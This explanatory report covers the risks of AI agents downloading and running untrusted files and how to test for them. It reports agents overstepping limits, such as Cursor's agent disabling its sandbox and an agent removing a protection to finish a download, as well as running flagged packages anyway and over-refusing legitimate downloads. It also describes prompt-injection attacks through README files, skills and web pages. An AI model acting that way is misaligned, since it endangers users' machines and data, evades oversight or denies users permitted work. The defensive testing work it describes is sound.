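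These checks would have worked less well on function-color, which Codex did install in Forever's virtual machine. The campaign behind it had gone unnoticed for about two years, so the package's age might have seemed reassuring. According to David, the security company Checkmarx describes function-color as a wrapper around a second package, which did the downloading. An agent that read only the package it had been told to install might have missed the harmful part. Searching the web would have been more useful, since Checkmarx and another firm, CloudSEK, had published warnings about the campaign, and so would asking why the user's task needed the package.

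Sometimes there is no harmful file to inspect. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that in June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed Claude Code setting up a project that contained no obvious malicious code. The routine setup steps led the agent to fetch and run code from outside the project, which gave the team remote control of the machine. Carefully reading every file beforehand might not have prevented this. A project's README, or setup guide, can also cause harm without installing anything. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests in which agents sent out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

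An add-on skill combines an instruction file with a package. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. *Weaponizing autonomy*, by the security vendor ThreatDown, describes a skill as a folder of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. It says attackers have begun using skills to make agents perform malicious actions. Scanning the scripts would not be enough to catch a bad skill, because the scripts might be harmless while the written instructions tell the agent to do damage with its own tools.

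### Which warning signs carry over?

Some of the warning signs for downloaded programs also apply to pasted commands, packages and instruction files, but an agent often has to look for them in a different place.

| Red flag | Pasted command | Instruction file | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The page may be genuine but compromised; the command may contain a second address | The folder does not show where the file came from | The registry is genuine even if the package is not |
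| Publisher | Usually no signature to check | Usually no signature to check | The registry names an account, which may be unfamiliar |
| File type | No file to examine | Plain text, as expected | A package, as expected |
| Wording | A website asks visitors to open a terminal | Guidelines ask the agent to change its settings or remove protections | Often none, because the documentation may be genuine |
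| Mismatch with the task | Reading a web page should not require a command | Tidying a folder should not require a new package | Often none, if the project appears to need the package |

File type is the least useful of these warning signs. People learn to distrust programs more than text, but an agent can turn text into actions. Security software may also be less likely to flag text files. Google Cloud describes an apparent coding exercise with a malicious settings file that could cause code to run when someone opened the project in an editor. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

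An agent has to consider where instructions came from as well as where it found them. An AGENTS.md file in the user's own folder looks like the user's work, even if it was downloaded. Browsers on Windows and macOS often record the web address a download came from, so an agent could sometimes discover that a website had supplied its instructions. It would need to check before obeying the file, but Codex reads its instruction files before it does anything else.

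A mismatch with the task is the warning sign that applies best to these cases, because an agent can notice it without knowing who wrote the instructions. It would have been a good reason to stop in Rehberger's test and in the Downloads folder case. It would have helped much less with the unregistered packages, because the agents were apparently following genuine documentation. The best clue for those packages was probably the publication date, which an agent would see only if it looked up the package before installing it.

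## How do permissions change the harm a file can do?

An agent that misses every warning sign may still do little damage if it cannot save or run the file. Permissions, meaning what an agent's software and the operating system allow it to do, differ greatly between products that look alike to the user.

Suppose an agent finds a harmful program posing as a VPN client. When run, the program looks for documents and passwords, sends them to a stranger, and sets itself to start whenever the computer does. The table shows what the program could do if each of five agents ran it, from the most restricted agent to the least.

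| What the agent can do | What the file can read | What it can change | What it can send out | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browse, but not download | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Save and open files | Nothing, unless opening it runs code | Nothing, unless opening it runs code | Nothing, unless opening it runs code | A copy in the Downloads folder |
| Run commands in a sandbox | Whatever the sandbox contains | Files in the sandbox and any folders it shares with the user | Anything it has read, if the sandbox has network access | Altered work files, and perhaps a stolen password |
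| Run programs under the user's desktop account | The user's documents, and often their browser logins | The user's files and settings | Anything it has read | A program that starts when the user logs in |
| Run programs as administrator | Nearly everything on the computer, including other people's files | The operating system and its security software | Anything it has read | Changes that may last until someone reinstalls the system |

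### A browser agent that cannot download

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, on 21 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not download files, run code in the browser, install extensions, or access other apps or the computer's files. It could not have downloaded the fake VPN client, however convincing the website was, but the user would also have had to download the real one without its help.

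A malicious web page could still do harm because the agent could use sites where the user had already logged in. OpenAI warned that hidden instructions on a page could lead the agent to steal data from those sites or take actions the user never intended, so an attacker might not need malware to get someone's email. Users could reduce this risk by running the agent in logged-out mode.

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still listed the same limits in June 2026, but OpenAI has since retired Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 July as the planned date for announcing the retirement and 9 August as the date Atlas would stop working. OpenAI directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has its own browser, and to a Chrome extension.

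OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT can start a download itself and "may ask before saving a file", so users can't count on being asked. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes settings that let a company's administrator block downloads on every website, and an employee's approval cannot override them. However, these settings apply to the browser, and Codex can also fetch files with commands, so blocking browser downloads doesn't necessarily keep files off the computer.

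### An agent that can save and open files

If the agent saves the fake VPN client without running it, the program can't read or send anything yet. But the user may later find it in the Downloads folder, remember asking for a VPN client, and run it. They might trust it more than a file they chose themselves because they assume the agent checked it.

A spreadsheet with harmful macros is a more immediate risk. Microsoft says Office may open a downloaded file in Protected View, a read-only mode that disables macros. An agent that has to fill in a downloaded spreadsheet has an ordinary reason to click Enable Editing, which ends Protected View. The macros are harder to switch back on because Office has disabled them in documents from the internet since 2022, according to a post on text/plain (2016, updated 2024), a blog by Microsoft's Eric Lawrence.

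A plain text file that is harmless to one agent may be harmful to another. Codex, for example, obeyed an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder.

### A command line inside a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what programs inside it can access. An agent with a command line in a sandbox can run the fake VPN client, and the harm depends mostly on what else is in the sandbox.

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's product for handing off longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session runs by default on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that the company creates for that session and destroys afterwards. In that sandbox, the fake VPN client could read and change the files Claude was working on, but could not reach private addresses on the user's home or office network. It also couldn't start again the next day, because the sandbox would no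 longer exist.

An attacker might still find the sandbox worth breaking into. It contains whatever the agent needs for the task, which might be a customer list or a company's unpublished accounts. If it also contains a password, the attacker can copy it and use it long after the sandbox is gone. But even a program that can read every file in the sandbox needs network access to send what it finds to the attacker.

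Anthropic restricts both. The only login tokens in the sandbox belong to that session and expire within hours, while the tokens that connect Claude to services such as Gmail stay outside. All traffic from the sandbox passes through a separate server that allows connections only to approved destinations, and nothing running in the sandbox can change that server's settings. For Enterprise customers, the sandbox has no network access by default. This arrangement is stronger than a sandbox the agent can switch off, as Cursor's agent did in Forever Security's test.

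Some harm could still reach the user through the finished work. Cowork saves the session's files to the user's account and can work in folders the user has connected from their computer. If the fake VPN client altered the figures in a spreadsheet, the user would receive the altered figures as Claude's work. The company's security software might not detect this either, because it can't monitor activity inside a Cowork sandbox.

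### The user's account and administrator rights

Anthropic also lets Claude control the desktop directly. It announced the feature in March 2026 and extended it to Windows on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

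A program that Claude starts on the desktop generally has the same access as one the user starts. The fake VPN client could read or encrypt the user's documents and could often copy the browser's login cookies, which would let the attacker into websites without a password. macOS requires the user's permission before a program reads certain folders, such as Documents, but a user who wants the VPN to work may well grant it.

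Claude asks the user before it controls each application, but these approvals don't limit what a program can do once Claude has started it. If the user approves only Finder, the Mac's file manager, and Claude opens the fake VPN client from there, the client can read the user's files without needing permission from Anthropic's software.

In Claude Code on the Mac, the approval prompt warns that letting Claude control Finder allows it to read or write any file, and that letting it control a terminal is equivalent to giving it a command line. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* says Claude can look at browsers but not operate them, and can click in terminals but not type. These limits would probably have stopped Rehberger's fake verification page, which required Claude to click a button in the browser and then paste a command into a terminal. But Claude Code also has a separate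 tool for running commands, and it uses that tool rather than the screen whenever a command will do the job.

With administrator rights, the fake VPN client could also read other people's files on the same computer, switch off the antivirus software and alter the operating system. Its request for an administrator's password would look normal for a VPN client. The owner might have to erase the disk to remove the program.

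On a laptop with one user, a malicious program usually doesn't need administrator rights to reach the photos, emails and bank logins, because they are already in that person's account. Administrator rights mostly make the program harder to detect and remove.

### What Claude and ChatGPT allow by default

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, can ask the user before every action, screen its own actions and stop only for some, or work with no checks. As of November 2026, Claude screens its own actions by default in the extension's newer side panel, which runs as a Cowork session. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before downloading a file even on a site where the user has said it may always act.

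It is less clear whether Claude asks before every download in the default mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists downloading a file among the high-risk actions that need confirmation, but the permissions guide does not include downloads among the actions for which Claude needs explicit permission in every mode.

The guide prohibits Claude from downloading files from untrusted sources in any mode. Anthropic doesn't define an untrusted source or explain how it enforces the ban. The extension blocks known piracy sites, which would help with some requests for pirated software, but no list can cover every bad site. According to the guide, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically when the user turns all approvals off. The ban must then depend largely on Claude's judgement of the source, which failed in the VPN test.

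OpenAI's main default check is on the website. Its built-in browser and its Chrome extension both ask the user before the agent uses a new site. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says the prompt is based on the site's host name, such as example.com. In the VPN test, such a prompt could have shown the user an odd address before the agent opened the site, but the user would have had to decide without seeing the page or knowing that the agent was about to download something from it. Claude's built-in browser also asks by default before it first acts on a site, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

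Chrome does little to limit downloads by either extension. Both ask for Chrome's downloads permission when the user installs them, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that this permission lets Claude download files from websites. Any further limits come from the products' own settings.

The products also differ in which logins they expose. The Chrome extensions work in the user's own browser, with the accounts already signed in. The built-in browsers keep their logins separate, although Claude's can import cookies if the user agrees. OpenAI also offers a browser on a remote computer. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that this browser doesn't use the personal browser's cookies or saved passwords. It stays signed in between tasks, however, so a malicious page might reach an account that the user signed in to for an earlier task. A separate browser on the same computer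 gives less protection against a harmful program, which may be able to read the files of every browser in the user's account on that computer.

Claude's desktop control is off by default. Once the user enables it, Claude asks before using each application, and some applications, such as trading platforms, are blocked. *Codex for (almost) everything* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the April 2026 update that let Codex operate the user's computer. Administrators can turn this ability off or restrict it to selected applications.

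In the Auto preset of Codex's command line, as OpenAI described it in March 2026, Codex could run commands in its working folder without asking. It needed approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that used the network. A harmful file already in the folder could therefore have run without a prompt, but it should have been unable to send anything out without the user's approval.

### When Windows and macOS check a download

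Windows and macOS have their own checks on downloaded files. These apply even if the agent suspects nothing, but they depend on how the file reached the computer and how it is launched.

On Windows, browsers attach a hidden label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet. *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) explains that Outlook does the same when it saves an email attachment. When someone double-clicks a marked program, Windows looks up its reputation through SmartScreen, runs any installed antivirus scanner, checks the program's digital signature and asks the user to confirm. An agent that downloads a program in a browser and double-clicks it triggers the same checks.

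An agent using a command line may not encounter these checks or prompts. Text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) explains that Windows relies on the downloading program to mark a file. Some command-line tools don't do this. Even a marked file can start from a command line without the checks or prompts, according to Lawrence's earlier post. Antivirus software that continuously scans the disk may still catch the file. Windows 11 also has an optional feature, Smart App Control, that examines all the code Windows loads, but many users won't have it switched on.

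The confirmation is also less useful when an agent is controlling the desktop, because the agent might be able to click through an ordinary warning. By default, though, Windows shows requests for administrator rights on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't click, so a person normally has to answer them.

The Mac equivalent of the mark is a quarantine flag. Safari and similar apps attach it to downloads, and most programs that unpack archives pass it on to the files inside, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What is Gatekeeper, and where can I see it?* (2019). When the user first opens downloaded software, macOS's Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer and is unaltered. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* adds that Gatekeeper checks for notarization, meaning Apple has scanned the software and found no known malware. Gatekeeper then asks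 the user to approve the first launch.

A command-line download may lack the quarantine flag, but macOS still makes some checks. According to *Advances in macOS Security*, WWDC Notes' summary of an Apple presentation, macOS since Catalina (2019) has checked software at first launch even when a program starts it directly, and has looked for malicious content at every launch whether or not the file is quarantined. The malware check works best against malware that Apple has already identified. Apple can withdraw its approval of a notarized app it finds to be malicious, and Macs check for withdrawals frequently, but this doesn't protect the first victims.

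Plain text files get past operating-system checks more easily. *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain, 2024) explains that Windows opens most types of downloaded file without a warning and prompts only for those it considers high-risk. Plain text normally isn't one of them. Gatekeeper, on macOS, checks apps, plug-ins and installers. An AGENTS.md file contains no program for either system to check, and a coding agent can read it without opening it in another application. If the agent follows the file's instructions and runs a program, these checks may apply to that program, but only if it arrives and starts in a way that triggers them.

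SmartScreen and Gatekeeper don't help much in a Linux sandbox. Cowork sessions that still run on the user's own computer execute code in a Linux virtual machine, even on Windows or a Mac, so neither tool checks programs inside it. An agent may also remove a check that does apply. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes a March 2026 finding that an agent in a simulated company removed a protection to finish a download.

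### The chain of probabilities

For a harmful program to hurt the user, the agent has to reach the source, download the file and run it, and the program then has to do damage. The probability of harm is the product of four factors:

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(download, if reached) × P(run, if downloaded) × P(harm, if run)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make 100,000 requests for a VPN client. The agent reaches a malicious source in 1 of every 500 requests. It then downloads the file half the time, runs 80% of the files it downloads, and 90% of the files it runs do harm. That gives 200 visits to a malicious source, 100 downloads, 80 executions and 72 harmed users.

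Suppose better judgement cuts the download rate from 50% to 5%, or a sandbox cuts the chance of harm after execution from 90% to 10%. The table gives the expected results per 100,000 requests, and all its numbers are invented.

| Change | Downloads | Executions | Harmed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Better judgement | 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Sandbox | 100 | 80 | 8 |
| Better judgement and sandbox | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
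| No permission to download | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's judgement affects the first three factors. A careful agent may choose the publisher's site over a forum post, decline the download, or stop before running the file. It can do little about the last factor, because by then the program is already running. Permissions can affect all four. Blocking a site prevents the visit, removing the download permission keeps the file off the disk, and a sandbox limits the damage. Some of these restrictions also stop the agent from installing the real VPN client, a drawback not included in the table.

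The 10 out of 10 result in the VPN test by Li and colleagues estimates the two middle factors, downloading and running, combined. The file ran in a container, so the test did not measure harm to a real user's computer.

Anthropic reports that its safeguards reduce the success rate of attacks on Claude in Chrome with Claude Opus 4.8 to less than 0.08% in internal tests. That figure covers prompt injection attacks, so it can't be used as the rate at which agents download or run untrusted files. A user who asks for a VPN client may get a bad copy from a page with no injected instructions.

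The factors also depend on one another. A second judgement just before execution may work less well than the first, because it only sees harmful files that have already fooled the agent, and the same model may well make the same mistake again. Suppose that this check catches 90% of harmful files in general. At that rate, it would leave only 1 of the 10 harmful files that a careful agent still downloads. If it catches only 2 of them, 8 remain. A sandbox doesn't have this problem, because it restricts a program no matter how convincing the program looks.

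The number of harmed users also doesn't measure how badly each one is harmed. Suppose a program on the user's desktop costs its victim $5,000 on average, and one in a nearly empty sandbox costs $200. With no change, the expected loss is $3.60 per request. Better judgement reduces it to 36 cents, and the sandbox to 1.6 cents. If the sandbox held a company password and had unrestricted network access, its harm rate and average loss could rise to the desktop figures, which would bring the expected loss back to $3.60.

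## How can a test tell harmful downloads from legitimate ones?

A test should include both harmful and legitimate downloads, because a useless agent that refused every download would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful files. The test should measure how often the agent runs the harmful files and how often it refuses the legitimate ones (its false refusal rate).

A refusal rate on its own can mislead. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of models on biology requests, Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of requests with potentially dangerous uses, but it also refused 91.5% of harmless ones. An attack success rate can mislead in the same way when a test includes no legitimate download, as in the VPN test by Li and colleagues.

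### Pairing the downloads

The basic test gives an agent the same request twice. For example, the user asks for a particular VPN client, and the agent finds the genuine client in one run and a harmful copy in the other. The user's wording, the computer, the permissions and the time limit stay the same.

The software around the model should also stay the same, because it can matter as much as the model. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested coding agents on projects whose setup instructions pointed to an untrusted package source. The same model caught the problem in all 10 runs inside one agent program, but in only 9 of 30 inside another.

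The harmful and legitimate downloads have to differ in a way the agent can discover. If their pages and files looked identical, no agent could tell which was harmful, and the test would measure only the agent's willingness to install software. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ScamWorld* by making sure that each of the 363 reported scam websites they rebuilt displayed a sign of the fraud before the agent's last chance to stop. About half of the original sites already contained at least part of that sign, and the researchers added it to the rest.

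The test also included 53 legitimate websites built in the same way. Six models fell for between 11% and 35% of the scams and completed between 94% and 100% of the legitimate tasks, so they avoided most scams without refusing everything. Most of the scams involved payments, and only six sites offered a program that differed from the one advertised. Five of the models never fell for these and Claude Haiku 5.5 did a third of the time, but six sites are too few to give a reliable rate.

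However, the legitimate sites in ScamWorld don't closely match the scam sites. Some fake signs of trustworthiness appear only on the scams, so an agent could score better by distrusting any page that displays them. In a paired test, the genuine VPN page would have the same customer reviews and security seals as the fake one.

The harmful and legitimate downloads should also have similar hosting. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a collection of phishing pages for researchers, takes its legitimate free-hosted pages from roughly the same mix of hosting providers as its phishing pages. Without this step, a detector could score well just by flagging free-hosted pages. An agent that rejected free-hosted downloads in the same way would refuse a lot of hobbyists' software.

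Researchers also need to check that the downloads they label legitimate really are. In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025), a safeguard refused 19 requests from a supposedly benign set. A manual review found that 11 of the refusals were appropriate, 3 were debatable and 5 were clear mistakes. Counting all 19 as mistakes would have made the number of false refusals almost four times as high.

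### Changing one thing at a time

A single pair shows whether the agent treats the harmful download differently, but not why. To find out why, researchers can start with a legitimate download and change one feature at a time. The grid below does this for the VPN request.

| Version | How the agent arrives | Site | Page text | File | What a comparison with version 1 would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
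| 1 | Search result | Publisher's address, ordinary design | Normal installation steps | Genuine, with the publisher's signature | (Shows whether the agent can install the client at all) |
| 2 | Forum post | As in 1 | As in 1 | As in 1 | Whether a forum link makes the agent more or less careful |
| 3 | Search result | Unfamiliar address, crude design | As in 1 | As in 1 | Whether the site's appearance alone puts the agent off |
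| 4 | Search result | As in 1 | Orders AI agents to install the file without asking the user | As in 1 | Whether the agent drops its usual checks when a page tells it to |
| 5 | Search result | As in 1 | As in 1 | Altered, with an unrelated company's signature | Whether the agent checks the file |
| 6 | Forum post | As in 3 | As in 4 | As in 5 | Whether the agent resists when everything is wrong at once |

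Version 6 resembles the VPN test by Li and colleagues, and version 1 is the control it lacked.

In versions 3 and 5, the site's appearance is misleading about whether the file is safe. Version 3 might be a volunteer's copy of the publisher's download page, with a dated design but the genuine file. Version 5 is what a visitor would find if criminals had broken into the publisher's site and replaced the installer. An agent that judged only by appearance would refuse the genuine file in version 3 and run the harmful one in version 5, but it would still pass a test that contained only versions 1 and 6.

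A good test would include several legitimate downloads that look odd, such as unsigned programs from small projects, and several harmful ones that look polished, like the cryptocurrency miner in the laboratory study by Lit and colleagues.

If the legitimate examples are too easy, a test can miss false refusals. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on pages with malicious pop-ups, and the attacks stopped working altogether. But when they replaced the malicious instructions in the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the detector raised a false alarm on 38.9% of the pages with one agent and 76.7% with another, compared with 1.1% before the retraining. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A test whose legitimate pages had no pop-ups might have missed the problem.

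Polished pages are hard for people to classify too. The three experienced annotators for *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) disagreed mostly about shopping and promotional pages on well-known platforms. These pages imitated a brand but had few of the usual oddities in their web addresses. Researchers who build their own downloads have an advantage because they know which file they altered.

The six versions don't test how the features combine. A forum post and an order on the page might each be harmless alone, yet the agent might obey the order after arriving from the post. Such an interaction could explain why, in the credit card test by Li and colleagues, the number was given away only when the agent arrived from Reddit. Testing every combination of the four features, with two settings each, would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. With ten programs and three runs of each version, that would be 480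 runs per agent, compared with 180 for the six versions.

### What counts as a refusal?

Researchers often score each run as a pass or a fail, which hides too much when downloads are involved. An agent might save a file, inspect its signature and delete it, which is sensible, or it might warn the user and then run the file anyway. A test should separately record whether and when the agent saved the file, inspected its signature, warned the user, ran the file or deleted it.

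| Outcome | What shows it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | The browser's log of addresses | Counting a visit as a failure, when a careful agent may look at a site before rejecting it |
| Downloaded | A new file on the disk | Treating a saved file as an executed one |
| Inspected | The agent checks the signature, the file's contents or the publisher | Assuming that an agent that inspected the file understood what it found |
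| Warned | A message to the user that names a concern | Giving credit for a warning that came after the file ran |
| Asked | The agent stops and waits for the user's answer | Counting a question as a refusal |
| Ran | A record made by the file itself | Assuming that a file that didn't run means the agent was careful |
| Refused | The agent declines and gives safety as the reason | Searching only for phrases such as "I can't" |
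| Failed through lack of skill | An error, a missed button or too many steps | Counting the failure as safe behaviour |

Agents often notice a risk and go ahead anyway. In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam in ScamWorld, it had noted a specific risk beforehand. In most of these cases, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, which a user might never see. A similar problem arose in Bagmar and Saraf's package tests, where an agent might install a package before reporting that it looked suspicious. They did not count this as catching the attack, because the code had already run.

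An agent may fail to run a harmful file because it lacks skill rather than because it is cautious. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examined 843 runs in which an agent did not do what a malicious instruction file told it to. The agents had usually not recognised a threat. They had overlooked the instruction, or mentioned it and carried on with their work. A more attentive agent might have obeyed it. This is another reason to include version 1 of the VPN download. If an agent can't install the genuine client, researchers learn little from its failure to install the fake.

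The timing of a refusal also matters. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that agents often accepted a harmful task at the first step and refused it partway through. An agent asked for a VPN client should accept the request and become cautious only when it reaches a bad site. Ideally it would then find the real client, so the agent should be able to reach the publisher's own site even in the harmful versions of the test. Researchers can then tell whether an agent rejected the bad copy or abandoned the task.

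If the agent asks the user what to do, a scripted reply should be the same in both halves of a pair and shouldn't indicate whether to run the file. "Yes, go ahead" would lead the agent to run the file every time it asked, while "Is it safe?" would hint that something was wrong.

### Stand-ins, isolation and logs

Researchers can use a harmless stand-in instead of real malware. The stand-in can record when it ran and with what permissions, then exit. The fake client and the genuine one can contain the same stand-in, with different signatures and download addresses.

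An agent that reads the code of a harmless stand-in for malware, such as the fake VPN client, and finds that it only writes one line to a log could reasonably conclude that it is safe to run. To address this, the researchers could include code that appears to send the user's documents to a stranger but cannot, or they could score the agent on whether it checked the publisher.

The test should run on a disposable machine with no real passwords and no connection to the outside internet. This protects other people's computers if an agent does something unexpected, and keeps the websites the same from one run to the next. But a careful agent might try to search for the publisher's real address or read reviews, which it can't do on an isolated network. The researchers would have to provide a local search engine and copies of the pages it would look for. Some agents wouldn't look. When Wu and colleagues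 explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

Automatic logs can show whether the agent visited the site, saved the file and ran it. Bagmar and Saraf based their scores on the packages installed on the machine at the end of each run. If the bad package was missing, the agent might have refused it or the installation might have crashed, so they also checked whether the agent had reported a threat.

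A human or a model has to judge whether the agent warned the user or just mentioned that the site was old, and whether it refused because of the file or because it was confused. Searching for set phrases isn't good enough. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge that read the answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then did what the user had asked. With Claude Opus 5, the phrase search missed many refusals written in a conversational style and gave 7.0%, compared with the judge's 11.5%.

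The paper also distinguishes a model's own refusals from blocks by a separate filter that its provider runs. In one set of requests to Opus 5, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. A developer who wants to reduce false refusals needs to know which one caused them.

Model judges make mistakes too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a plausible explanation can lead a judge to approve an unsafe action. It recommends fixed checks for firm rules and calibrated judges for the rest. For downloads, this means a judge should never decide whether the file ran. Wu and colleagues followed the same principle in their scam tests, and compared their judge with human readers on 111 of the agents' responses. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

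The judge's definitions can still change the result. Wu and colleagues counted any warning about a suspicious site as a detection if the agent also stopped. By that definition, the six models detected between 65% and 81% of the scams. When the agent also had to name a specific sign of fraud, the range was 58% to 80%. In almost half of the detections, the agent had stopped before the decisive evidence was on the screen. Only tests on closely matched legitimate sites would show whether an agent that stops this early is good at spotting scams or would also stop at honest websites that look a bit odd.

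### The Step-Zero study

In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with matched harmful and harmless files. An agent normally opens an archive to find out what it contains, but opening it may do damage before the agent can judge the file. The researchers call this first opening Step Zero.

The study tested seven agent systems: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Qwen Code, mini-SWE-agent, gptme and smolagents. Each ran with the same six models, for a total of 42 combinations. In the main test, the agent received only the location of a ZIP archive, so it was free to decide what to do.

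The harmful archive contained 169 items. Its table of contents listed one item as 64 bytes, but that item took up 8 MiB (about 8 million bytes) when unpacked. In the harmless twin, the item was 64 bytes. An agent that listed the contents would see the same names and sizes for both archives. The researchers recorded whether the unpacked files exceeded 4 MiB, a limit they did not tell the agents about.

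The harmful archive exceeded the limit in 32 of the 42 combinations, and the harmless twin in none. Over three rounds, the totals were 98 of 126 and 0 of 126. The researchers recorded everything each agent sent to its model and checked the disk every 20 milliseconds. From these records, they found that in 26 of the 32 cases, the archive exceeded the limit before the model had seen any of the contents.

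The researchers explain that the contrast between 32 and 0 shows that the extra data came from the harmful file. It doesn't show that the agents handled the harmless archive more carefully, because that archive could not have exceeded the limit whatever they did with it. How often the agents unpacked each archive is a better measure of whether they treated the two differently. They unpacked the harmful one 33 times out of 42 and the harmless one 37 times, so they hardly distinguished between them, which isn't surprising because the listings were identical.

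The next step was to make the archive honest. With four of the models, the researchers tried an archive that gave the true size of 8 MiB in its table of contents. It exceeded the limit in all 28 combinations, including 12 in which the agent had already read a listing that showed the size. The false label had made no difference to these agents. (Nobody had told them about the limit, though, and 8 MiB is very little on a modern disk. With a 64 MiB item, the agents still exceeded the limit in 27 of 28 cases.)

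The researchers also tested files from a web address. The server supplied a short text and a file name, and in the harmful version the text did not belong under that name. Some versions included a digest, which is a short code calculated from a file's correct contents. A recipient can use it to check whether someone has swapped the file. Agents given a digest did well at first, calculating the code themselves in 37 of 42 cases and saving the wrong text in only one.

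However, the web address contained the word "digest", and an agent could guess the correct text from the file name. When the researchers removed both clues and repeated the test with four of the models, the agents calculated the code in 14 of 28 cases, down from 26, and saved the wrong text in 7, up from 1. When explicitly asked to save the file, the agents saved the wrong text in 27 of 28 cases. In 12 of the 28, they pointed out the mismatch but still saved the file.

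Another clue distorted the results in the versions without a digest. The harmful text contained the name "project-beta", but the file was called "project-alpha". Agents saved the file in 37 of 126 harmful cases and 60 of 126 harmless ones. When neutral, random text replaced "project-beta", four of the models saved the harmful and harmless files equally often, 8 times out of 28 each. A tester who gave the fake VPN client a suspicious file name could likewise credit an agent with checking the source when it had only read the name.

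The results also varied by model. In 20 of 21 runs, Gemini 4 Argon looked inside the archive before doing anything that could unpack it, and it went on to unpack it in only 8. But it also saved the most files with mismatched digests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best at rejecting those files, but it exceeded the archive limit every time. A model's results on one kind of file are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle another.

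Qin and colleagues used harmless data throughout and gave each run its own restricted account and an empty folder. An automatic rule searched the agents' messages for statements that a file didn't match its label. It flagged ten statements about harmless files, but the researchers read them and found that only two were false alarms.

The study measures the harm done by unpacking and saving files. One variation also included a request to run the tests inside the archive, but no version included a malicious program to run or a suspicious website to judge, so the study's rates don't measure how often agents would install a fake VPN client. Its method would be fairly easy to adapt to a test of that, especially the practice of removing a clue and running the same pair again.

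### Comparing two agents

Suppose a paired test gives these invented results. Agent A refuses 90% of harmful downloads and 47% of legitimate ones. Agent B refuses 70% of harmful downloads and 3% of legitimate ones. Suppose also that one download in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use.

| Per 1,000 downloads | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful files run | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate files refused | About 470 | About 30 |
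| Share of refusals that are correct | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Agent A runs a third as many harmful files as Agent B, but it blocks almost half of what its user wants to install. Per 1,000 downloads, A refuses about 440 more legitimate files than B and prevents 0.2 more harmful executions, which is about 2,200 extra false refusals for each extra harmful file it stops.

Whether A or B is better depends on what each error costs. If a false refusal costs the user $1 in lost time and running a harmful file costs $5,000, A is better, because its errors cost about $970 per 1,000 downloads and B's cost about $1,530. If a false refusal costs $5 instead, B is better, because its errors cost about $1,650 and A's cost about $2,850. In a sandbox where a harmful file does only $200 of damage, B is much better even if a false refusal costs $1, because its errors cost about $90 and A's cost about $490.

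The proportion of harmful files also matters. If one download in 100 were harmful, A would make only about 220 extra false refusals for each extra harmful file it stopped. People who often download obscure software might reasonably prefer A, while an office worker who installs well-known programs might find A unbearable and switch it off.

A single accuracy score would not show this choice. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate files, A would be right 71.5% of the time and B 83.5%. With one harmful file in 1,000, an agent that never refused anything would be right 99.9% of the time. *FraudSMSWalker* (2026) tests whether agents can recognise fraudulent text messages and the pages they link to. A rule that called every case legitimate scored 52.5% for accuracy on that test but caught no fraud.

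False refusals also differ in how much trouble they cause. If an agent rejects a legitimate copy of the VPN client and finds another one a minute later, the user may never notice. Asking the user a question interrupts them briefly. An agent that gives up on the task fails the user completely. The costs above would be more realistic with a separate figure for each of these outcomes.

### Counting repeated runs

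An agent may refuse a file once and run it the next time, so researchers often repeat each task and then have to decide how to combine the results. For OS-BLIND, a set of tests for computer-use agents, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs.

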